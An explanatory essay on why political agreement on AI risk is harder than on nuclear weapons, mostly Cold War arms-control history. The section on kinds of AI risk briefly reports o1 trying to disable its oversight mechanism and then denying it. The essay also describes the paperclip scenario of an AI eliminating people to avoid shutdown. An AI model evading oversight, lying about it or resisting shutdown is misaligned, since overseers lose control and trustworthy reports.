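# Why political agreement is harder to reach on AI risk than on nuclear weapons

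## What is being compared

Some scientists believe that nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) could each cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. Governments have made agreements about the nuclear danger since the 1950s, including governments that agreed on little else. Agreements about AI are newer and so far less substantial, and politicians within a single country often disagree about what the danger is. The two are nonetheless constantly compared. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to the nuclear field for lessons about governing AI, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) called the comparison ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates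 and the media.

### The claim

One explanation for the difference in politics is that nuclear war is a binary threat, while AI is a diffuse risk. On this account, anyone can picture nuclear war as one event, with a known cause, that either happens or does not. Hiroshima and Nagasaki settled whether the weapons work. A conservative and a socialist, or an American general and a Soviet one, could therefore fear the same thing. AI risk involves many harms, causes and actors, and no single event marks its arrival. Two people can both worry about AI and have hardly any worry in common, because the possible harms include cyberattacks, unemployment, surveillance and machines that escape control. Experts disagree about which of these are serious and whether the worst is possible at all, and meanwhile people want the technology.

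Afina and Lewis (2023) set out much of this case early on in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. They wrote that nuclear weapons posed a "known, quantifiable existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) from early in their development. They argued that deep fear of nuclear war was a key motive for the arms control treaties and for founding the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. For AI, they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a comparable danger. They also noted that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can find, while AI is essentially software and has uses everywhere.

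The remark about evidence is now more dated than the rest. By September 2026 the same institute had taken a different tone. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) said that a warning from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, "should be taken seriously", but not used as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing.

Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden, said in July 2025 that the nuclear danger is a little easier to understand than the danger from AI because "it's not an evolving risk". She was speaking in Chicago at a meeting of nuclear experts and Nobel laureates, which the journalist Matthew Gault described in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* By her account, weapons programs and uses change, but the underlying capacity of the weapon does not. If she is right, an agreement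 about warheads still covers the same object ten years later, while one based on current AI systems may miss the systems that matter in two years.

AI, unlike nuclear fission, is what economists call a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did. An interviewee named Matthews made this point in Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), and he thought it made AI harder to regulate, since people are less inclined to restrict a technology as it becomes more useful. The number of parties also matters, and tens of firms and countries are developing AI, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The claim therefore has several parts (visibility, dispute, change over time, usefulness and the number of actors), and some could be true even if others are false.

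### Kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" is a loose term. More than 100 experts produced the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labor market, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. For political purposes, the useful division is similar: misuse, loss of control, and slow social or economic harm.

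Misuse means that a person or a government deliberately does harm with an AI system. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyberattack on technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (The Progressive, 2026) reports that AI agents carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on their own. Misuse has a culprit, but the chain from decision to damage is longer than with a missile. Gibbons compares the head of an AI company who releases a model to a president who can order a launch. Both are individuals with enormous responsibility, but the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it.

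Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. No such catastrophe has happened, so the examples are small ones from tests. According to The Progressive, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its own oversight mechanism in late 2024, and when researchers later asked it about this, 99 percent of its answers were denials.

Experts are furthest apart on this kind of risk, and they disagree about what sort of thing AI is rather than about the exact probability of disaster. In a September 2026 post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the AI researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. At the other end, CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* places such warnings in a long line of imaginary catastrophes and argues that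 only global nuclear war has ever posed a real existential threat. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species and class it with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal".

Slow social or economic harm can occur without an attacker or a malfunction. The International AI Safety Report found early evidence of falling demand for easily replaced work such as writing and translation, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*. It also noted newer research showing no significant effect on overall employment, along with possible effects on junior software engineers and customer service agents. A translator who loses half her clients has clearly been harmed, but the harm has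 no single date and no one can be charged with it. Such harm is also hard to address in a treaty because the same change lowers somebody else's costs.

### One event or many

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws the distinction most directly relevant to the comparison with nuclear war, between decisive and accumulative paths to catastrophe. On the decisive path, an abrupt, large-scale event leads to extinction or to a decline from which humanity cannot recover. She considers this the conventional view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

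Her example of the decisive path is Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. Someone gives a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system acquires more computing power because that helps it make paperclips. The extra power also makes it better at acquiring other resources and harder to interrupt. Because people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, it eliminates them. In this scenario, a single cause affects every part of society and nothing slows it down.

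To illustrate the accumulative path, she imagines the year 2040. Fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, household devices are full of security holes, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. These harms are serious but survivable. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, people no longer believe official information, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The figures are part of the story, not a forecast. The cyberattack triggers the collapse, but a sturdier society might have recovered from it, so a government that waited for the attack before acting would have missed the period when it could still change the outcome.

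Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small harms and their interactions. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring critical thresholds, the points beyond which accumulated harm becomes catastrophic. She concedes that such monitoring needs considerable development, and she leaves open where the thresholds lie. That may be acceptable in a philosophical paper, but it is harder to accept for a legislator, who has to set a limit on harm.

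A related idea, gradual disempowerment, requires no trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to pay for labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. A shop sells coffee to people because they have money, and they mostly have money because their work is worth paying for. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink as a source of income, and ordinary people lose some of their power to steer what the economy produces. Similarly, a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens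 think.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might well not stop gradual loss of control in time. Pressure in one system spills into the others. Companies that gain from replacing workers, for example, can spend the gains on influencing law and opinion. In the milder version, the economy grows throughout, so the usual indicators look healthy while human influence declines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also lists the lack of a single agent or event behind gradual loss of control as a defining feature.

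Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people have often organized against technologies or adapted them to other purposes, and that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture before the AI arrives. He admits that his historical cases are mainly heuristic. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but argue that competition will displace those who resist. The two sides disagree about whether people will notice the problem while they can still act, and neither has data on this. This matters for political agreement because, on Jedlička's account, even a diffuse risk could provoke a political reaction quite suddenly.

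### Three levels of consensus

People who say that there is, or is not, a consensus about AI risk may mean any of three things.

- **Shared public worry** exists when large numbers of people tell a pollster that they are concerned.
- **Cross-party agreement** exists when voters or legislators of rival parties support the same measure.
- **Agreement between states** exists when governments accept a common commitment, preferably with some means of checking that the others keep it.

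Political agreement can mean shared worry, support for a bill, or an agreement between states. Shared worry is the easiest to reach, because someone who fears for her job and someone who fears a new bioweapon can give a pollster the same answer without saying what should be done. To support the same bill, they have to agree on what to do. An agreement between states is harder still, since each government also has to believe that its rivals will hold back.

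In the autumn of 2026, the United States had the first but not much of the others. Concern was not new there. In 2024 YouGov had found that 39 percent of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, which also noted how little public protest there had been compared with climate change and nuclear war. On September 9, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post had 170 million views within days. Not everyone who saw it necessarily agreed, but the warning had plainly reached people outside the field.

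Policy did not keep pace. That same week, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei, 2026) said that the White House, Congress and the leading companies had made "no serious effort" to control AI, and *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the available remedies faced "tremendous roadblocks". VandeHei was giving a columnist's opinion, but the measure on offer by early October was an accord from President Trump billed as "morally binding", and *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) pointed out that it let AI companies define the scope of their own oversight. Smith thought that China was not yet properly scared.

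### Two complications

The word "binary" describes nuclear war better than nuclear policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* applies it to possession of nuclear weapons, since "you either have them or you don't", and contrasts this with the strategic value of AI, which comes in degrees. That is a fair description of going from no bomb to one bomb, but after that governments argue about quantities. In a speech that Angry Planet reprints, General George Lee Butler, the last head of the US Strategic Air Command, recalled that the war plan he inherited assigned some 10,000 weapons to 12,500 targets. How many of those weapons were too many is a question of degree, and Kasirzadeh uses the steady build-up of nuclear arsenals as an example of accumulating risk.

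The effects of nuclear war were less clear than the contrast with AI suggests. In a February 2024 article, part of which appears as CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compared AI to nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climatic and social disruption that could follow a nuclear war. They warned that "all-or-nothing thinking" drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. The vivid danger of nuclear weapons also did not make agreement permanent. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* described hard-won global understandings as collapsing and set its symbolic clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

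Some AI scenarios are also as abrupt as a war. The paperclip story is a binary threat, and so is the extinction that Coxon and Hubinger warned about. These scenarios differ from nuclear war in that nobody has seen one and many experts do not believe in them. Lost translation work, by contrast, is gradual and already measurable. So "AI danger is abstract and disputed" and "AI danger is gradual" are separate explanations for the lack of agreement. If gradualness were the only obstacle, warnings of sudden extinction should have moved people much as the bomb did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that these warnings had not produced sustained mobilization as of November 2025, but it was written ten months before Coxon's resignation.

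## How visible nuclear danger led to agreements

The visible destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made people afraid of nuclear weapons, but this fear was not enough to produce a treaty. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963. Documents now show much of what else was needed, though historians still have to infer some of the steps.

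During the Cold War, whenever an arms agreement with the Soviet Union came to a vote in the Senate, majorities of both parties supported it. The political scientists Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), list the votes by party on American-Soviet arms treaties, including these five:

| Agreement | Year of vote | Senate vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor |
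|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1969 | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | 88–2 | 96% | 100% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |

Shared fear is one possible explanation for these majorities. Another is that presidents worked hard for them and sometimes paid for them.

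### Fallout and the test ban

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield equivalent to eight million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was about fifteen million, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Dangerous fallout covered a far larger area than they had estimated. It fell on the people of a nearby atoll and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose crew developed radiation sickness. One of them died, and radiation certainly played a part in his death, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, an edition of declassified American documents. In the same period a group of Hiroshima victims, the "Hiroshima Maidens", came to the United States for treatment and drew more attention to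 radiation. Bravo was a focusing event, meaning a sudden and widely noticed event that pushes a problem up the political agenda.

However, it drew attention to a diffuse risk. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Each one added to the radioactive debris falling around the world, and people worried about cumulative contamination and genetic damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics, while its own internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. The size of the harm is still uncertain. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by US health agencies which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Fallout had a lot in common with the slower kinds of AI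 risk, in that several governments were responsible, it built up slowly, the science was disputed and no one could identify the victims.

Campaigners made nuclear fallout a personal concern by measuring it in children's teeth. Strontium-90, a radioactive isotope in fallout, behaves chemically like calcium. It fell with the rain onto pastures, passed into cows' milk, and ended up in children's bones and teeth, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* explains. In St. Louis, a group of scientists and physicians asked parents to donate their children's baby teeth and collected more than 250,000, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014). The results suggested that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950.

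Parents in Missouri could relate to strontium in their own children's teeth more easily than to a figure like fifteen megatons. The strontium had got there through ordinary milk, without a war, and parents could object to that whatever they thought of the Soviet Union. The survey did not show that the children were ill, but it gave a worldwide, invisible hazard a number that anyone could follow from year to year.

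Some accounts credit the survey with the treaty. According to The Appendix, it "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* reports that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, received information from the study, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that a physician named Eric Reiss presented the results to the Senate in support of the treaty. This shows that the findings reached decision-makers, but not that they persuaded Kennedy, who had favored a test ban since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963), he did speak of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood", but he also argued that the treaty would strengthen national security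 and reduce world tension.

Years of publicity had not turned Americans firmly against testing, either. In July 1961 a Gallup poll found that they approved of it by two to one. In 1963 Gallup found that they favored the treaty by 63 percent to 17, according to Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025). A person could want American tests while the Soviet Union was free to test and still prefer that neither country did, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. Fear of fallout may have turned into support for a particular measure only once a mutual deal was available.

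Inside governments, other concerns counted for at least as much as the public outcry. The clearest documented effect of the outcry was on Eisenhower. He told the National Security Council in May 1954, two months after Bravo, that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he thought accepting a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot. One of Kennedy's central motives was to stop the spread of the bomb. In March 1963 he warned of a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, and his advisers worried most about China. Soviet leaders worried about a nuclear West Germany. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for Kennedy in Moscow, believed Khrushchev also wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. So the two superpowers shared an interest in restraining third countries, apart from any shared fear of war.

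The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kennedy once remarked at a White House meeting that it was "insane" that two men on opposite sides of the world could end civilization. According to Burr and Montford, the crisis increased both sides' interest in a nuclear test ban. But negotiators could not agree on inspections for a complete ban, and Khrushchev rejected a partial one until late spring 1963. Secret letters and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy at American University in June improved the atmosphere, and in July the negotiators finished a treaty text within ten days. It is therefore a reasonable inference, but only an inference, that the crisis led to the treaty.

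The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Atmospheric tests were the main source of fallout. Verifying a ban on underground tests would have required inspectors on Soviet soil, an idea Khrushchev hated. Either fact could explain why the negotiators exempted underground tests, and there is no evidence in the documents that only one of them mattered.

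Ratification raised different worries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued in April 1963 for testing "in all environments", and their opposition would have doomed the treaty. They accepted it once the White House met their conditions on further testing and monitoring. Fascinating Politics recounts that the Chiefs then helped win over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate. Eisenhower and Nixon also supported the treaty. Dirksen argued that ratification would blunt Soviet efforts to paint Americans as warmongers, which Eisenhower had long complained about. The physicist Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb, said the treaty would give the Soviets an edge. In *The Senate*, Terchek (1970) describes a senator who spoke at great length about the treaty's military aspects to establish his credentials, because many undecided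 colleagues were preoccupied with military questions. If that was typical, the last votes depended on military advantage rather than on fallout in milk. Eight Republicans and eleven Democrats voted against the treaty.

The treaty dealt with the part of the danger that people could measure at home. PeaceVoice reports that strontium-90 in baby teeth then fell by half in four years. Underground testing became routine, and Burr and Montford judge that it helped the superpowers keep developing nuclear arms.

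### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed a danger that was not yet visible, because the bombs it was meant to prevent had not been built. In 1969 an American official speculated that without the treaty the number of nuclear powers would triple in ten years, according to Time's *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, which named West Germany, Israel, Sweden, India and Japan among the countries best equipped to build a bomb. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had suggested the basis for a bargain to the Soviet ambassador in August 1962. He said the two governments disagreed about which countries would be more threatening with nuclear weapons, but both would be better off if none of those countries had any.

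Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to accept inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised help with civil nuclear energy and negotiations "in good faith" toward ending the arms race. The superpowers gave up the freedom to hand nuclear weapons to their allies, but kept their own arsenals. The countries without the bomb gave up more, and some resented it. Franz Josef Strauss, the West German finance minister, called the treaty "a Versailles of cosmic proportions". Germans and Japanese also feared that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets. France and China did not join the treaty.

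In Washington, the timing of the nonproliferation treaty was more controversial than its principle. The Senate had passed a resolution on nonproliferation by 84–0 in May 1966, according to Voteview's *89th Congress > Senate > Vote 300*. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Nixon, then running for president, opposed ratification. About two weeks after taking office, he asked the Senate to approve the treaty in his *Message to the Senate Requesting Advice and Consent to Ratification* (Nixon, 1969), adding that he still condemned the invasion. According to Time, he hoped to ease the way for arms limitation talks. To reassure skeptics, he also told officials to make clear that the treaty created no new American commitments abroad, an instruction Kissinger recorded in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*. Seven Democrats and eight Republicans voted against the treaty,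 as Jacobson (2010) reports in *Adm. Mike Mullen says past arms treaty ratifications have been bipartisan*.

The officials' own fear of proliferation is well documented. The claim that public alarm pushed them into the treaty is an inference, and a weaker one than in the case of fallout. For AI, this suggests that governments can act on a forecast if enough of them dislike the predicted outcome and the most powerful ones do not have to give up much.

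The agreements of 1972 did require the superpowers to limit themselves. Each feared that the other would pull ahead, and missile defense made this worse because a country whose missiles could be shot down had a reason to build more of them or to put several warheads on each. Senator Edmund Muskie noted in the Congressional Record that the American multiple-warhead system, known as MIRV, was originally meant to penetrate a large Soviet defense. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains that the SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of strategic ballistic missiles for five years but allowed some replacement and modernization. The United States accepted that the Soviet Union would have more missiles, and the Soviet Union accepted an American lead in technology, especially in multiple warheads.

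The fear of nuclear attack could also lead people to oppose such a deal. The two senators who voted against the ABM Treaty, one from the Conservative Party and one Democrat, called it "immoral" because it gave up a means of defending Americans, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. They feared the same destruction as everyone else, but to support a limit on defenses, a senator also had to accept a theory about how the other side would respond.

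Nixon worked to win an overwhelming vote. When his defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs made a late demand for new weapons, the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said the Chiefs had asked for what the administration was "determined to do anyway". Nixon told an aide to assure influential people on the right that he was "not being taken in". He also backed an amendment by Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, that called for equality in the next agreement.

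Kreps and colleagues use a formal model to explain why ratification was cheap for Nixon. Each politician *i* in the home country weighs military strength against everything else the money could buy:

*Uᵢ* = (1 − *m_D*) + *gᵢ* × *m_D* / (*m_D* + *m_F*)

Here *m_D* and *m_F* are the shares of their resources that the home country and the foreign rival devote to the military. As the home country arms itself, the first part of the expression shrinks because less is left for consumption, and the second part grows because a stronger country gets more of whatever the two are competing over. The weight *gᵢ* is how much the politician values that prize, so it is high for a hawk and low for a dove.

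The president and a few specialist legislators know whether the rival can be trusted to keep a treaty, but most senators do not. These senators learn little from a strong dove's signature, because a strong dove would want to cut weapons even if the rival would cheat. A moderate hawk would sign only if the cuts were safe, so a moderate hawk's signature is evidence that they are. A dovish president can provide similar evidence by winning the endorsement of a hawkish specialist, usually in exchange for more spending on weapons outside the treaty. This extra spending is the "ratification premium" in the paper's title.

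On this account, cross-party agreement depended a good deal on who vouched for the treaty. Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their model because, they say, voters seldom follow the details. Just before the Senate approved the New START treaty in 2010, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. The assumption is fair for a quiet year like 2010, but in the 1980s the White House believed that voters were paying attention, and it worried about them.

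### The freeze and *The Day After*

Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 with little interest in arms control. By November his administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that had led the opposition to President Carter's arms agreements, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. NATO was preparing to deploy 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, to offset Soviet missiles in the east. Some officials spoke carelessly about nuclear war, and huge demonstrations followed in Europe.

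In the United States, protesters united around an unusually simple demand. *The SDI*, a study of the antinuclear movement, recounts that in 1979 the defense analyst Randall Forsberg introduced a Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race, which asked both superpowers to adopt "an immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support it without understanding the differences between missiles, and it did not ask the United States to disarm first. In the autumn of 1982, ten states held referendums on a freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. The results were not binding, but they showed that a proposal on a technical subject could win elections.

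The White House took the freeze movement seriously. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, recalled the freeze as "a serious partisan political threat that could affect the election in '84". He chaired a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies, and told them and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. In April 1982 Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. But he also lobbied hard against freeze resolutions in Congress, and that November he charged that Soviet agents had instigated the movement. Terry Dolan, a conservative organizer, was therefore exaggerating when he complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration.

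A year later, in late 1983, a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan gave people a new reason to think that nobody could win a nuclear war. The team calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill the continents and ruin harvests, even in countries far from the fighting. Because of this effect, called nuclear winter, an attacker's own population might starve even if no one fired back. Sagan published the warning in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. Critics with milder results later spoke of a "nuclear autumn". Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in an interview in 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev said long afterward that the models had been a great stimulus to the Soviet side. In those remarks, neither man tied the research to a particular concession.

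On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan had seen a tape at Camp David on October 10, and wrote in that day's *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He ended the entry by concluding that the United States must do "all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there is never a nuclear war, which complicates the claim that this was the moment he changed his mind. Gizmodo takes the conclusion to mean that he thought the film vindicated his tough policy. He could well have been shaken and still have thought so. The film's own effect on him is impossible to isolate, because the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed him two days before the broadcast, and American missiles were about to arrive in Europe.

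The broadcast also affected viewers less than one might expect from an audience of a hundred million. Researchers who surveyed people before and after it generally found that it made nuclear war more prominent in their minds but hardly changed their opinions about arms policy. Viewers could still disagree about whether the right response was a freeze or a stronger deterrent.

### The INF Treaty

The treaty that came out of these years began partly as public relations. On November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed all of its intermediate-range missiles there. The Soviet Union would have had to give up 1,100 missiles in exchange for some the United States had not yet built. Thomas Graham, then a senior arms control official, said the administration wanted the negotiations to fail so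 that deployment could go ahead, though others denied it. Reagan and his top officials all connected the proposal to antinuclear feeling, and one of them, Richard Burt, told a leader of the European protests that "we got the idea from your banners".

The offer then became difficult to abandon. Secretary of State George Shultz said that Europeans would accept the missiles only if they believed "an honest-to-God negotiation" was under way. Congress would not pay for even a reduced number of the new MX missiles without a commitment to disarmament. In March 1983 Reagan shelved the zero option for a compromise, but that failed too. The breakthrough came in February 1987, when Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since 1985, stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles also cover Reagan's planned missile defense. He told the Politburo that this would be "our response to the state of public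 opinion around the world". Shultz recalled that by then, going back on the offer to eliminate the missiles would have been "political dynamite".

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty that December. It eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the historian Stephan Kieninger. The loudest opposition came from Reagan's own side. The Conservative Caucus called the treaty "appeasement", and the Senate Republican leader, Robert Dole, said he did not trust Gorbachev. Margaret Thatcher admitted that she had gone along with the zero option hoping the Soviets would never accept it. Even so, 91 percent of voting Republican senators supported the treaty. This fits the model of Kreps and colleagues, since hardly anyone could accuse Reagan of being soft on communism.

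### Whether public fear moved Reagan

Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve. Wittner argues that public pressure, much of it exerted through Congress, allied governments and Gorbachev, made nuclear disarmament a top priority for the Reagan administration. The Nation calls the INF Treaty a "result of" the mass movements. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, disagreed, saying in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." He credited the military build-up, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis made a similar argument, though Gorbachev and his advisers denied that American strength had intimidated them. Other historians, including Paul Lettow, think Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons and was pursuing his own goal. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the talks on long-range weapons, which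 ran alongside those on the INF Treaty, to support American military primacy.

Wittner has the better evidence about Reagan's first term. His witnesses include officials who saw the freeze campaign as a threat and had no reason to exaggerate its influence, and they say that protest affected the administration's statements and offers. His evidence is weaker for the treaty itself. The campaign lost momentum after Reagan's reelection in 1984, three years before the signing, and the zero option produced no agreement until the Soviet Union had a new leader. Public fear helps explain why the administration made the offer, but not why it succeeded in 1987 after failing in 1983.

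Reagan's own convictions fill part of that gap, and Wittner grants that he was more open to disarmament than many people realized. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons, and Reagan welcomed the idea, to the dismay of his national security officials. Shultz told the State Department's arms control group to start working on it. He said he knew that many of them opposed the goal, but "the president of the United States doesn't agree with you", and the issue was also "a political hot button".

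## Where nuclear agreement failed

Governments failed to agree about nuclear weapons in 1946, even though the threat was visible and binary. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was recent, a catastrophic war had just ended, and only one country had the bomb. The United States proposed that year to put the technology under international control, but the proposal had failed by December. After Hiroshima, the superpowers took 18 years to restrict nuclear tests and almost 27 to limit the number of their missiles. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. She notes that several of the people involved did not believe anyone could stop the spread.

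### The Baruch Plan

Some scientists foresaw a nuclear arms race before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of one and urged him to begin talks with the Soviet Union on controlling atomic energy. His appeal led to no talks at the time, but similar ideas became official policy within months of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute this partly to public fear of the bomb, and also to the recent war, the founding of the United Nations and the new prestige of atomic scientists.

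In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not work. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own all the world's fissionable raw material and carry out every activity with a military application. Countries could still run power plants, using material that the authority had "denatured", which the consultants wrongly believed would make it unusable in bombs. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have a great advantage over the rest. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases,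 but would continue its atomic work until the authority existed.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch had the power to make policy, and he gave mining and refining back to private industry. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan with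 little loss.

Baruch presented the plan on June 14, 1946, beginning, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Historians think the Soviet government expected a refusal and made the offer mainly as propaganda.

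The Soviet Union had understandable reasons to object to Baruch's version. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said that its only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Stalin also did not want foreign inspectors in the country and was fully committed to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The two delegations argued at length about the veto, although Wallace and Acheson both thought it made no practical difference, since if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

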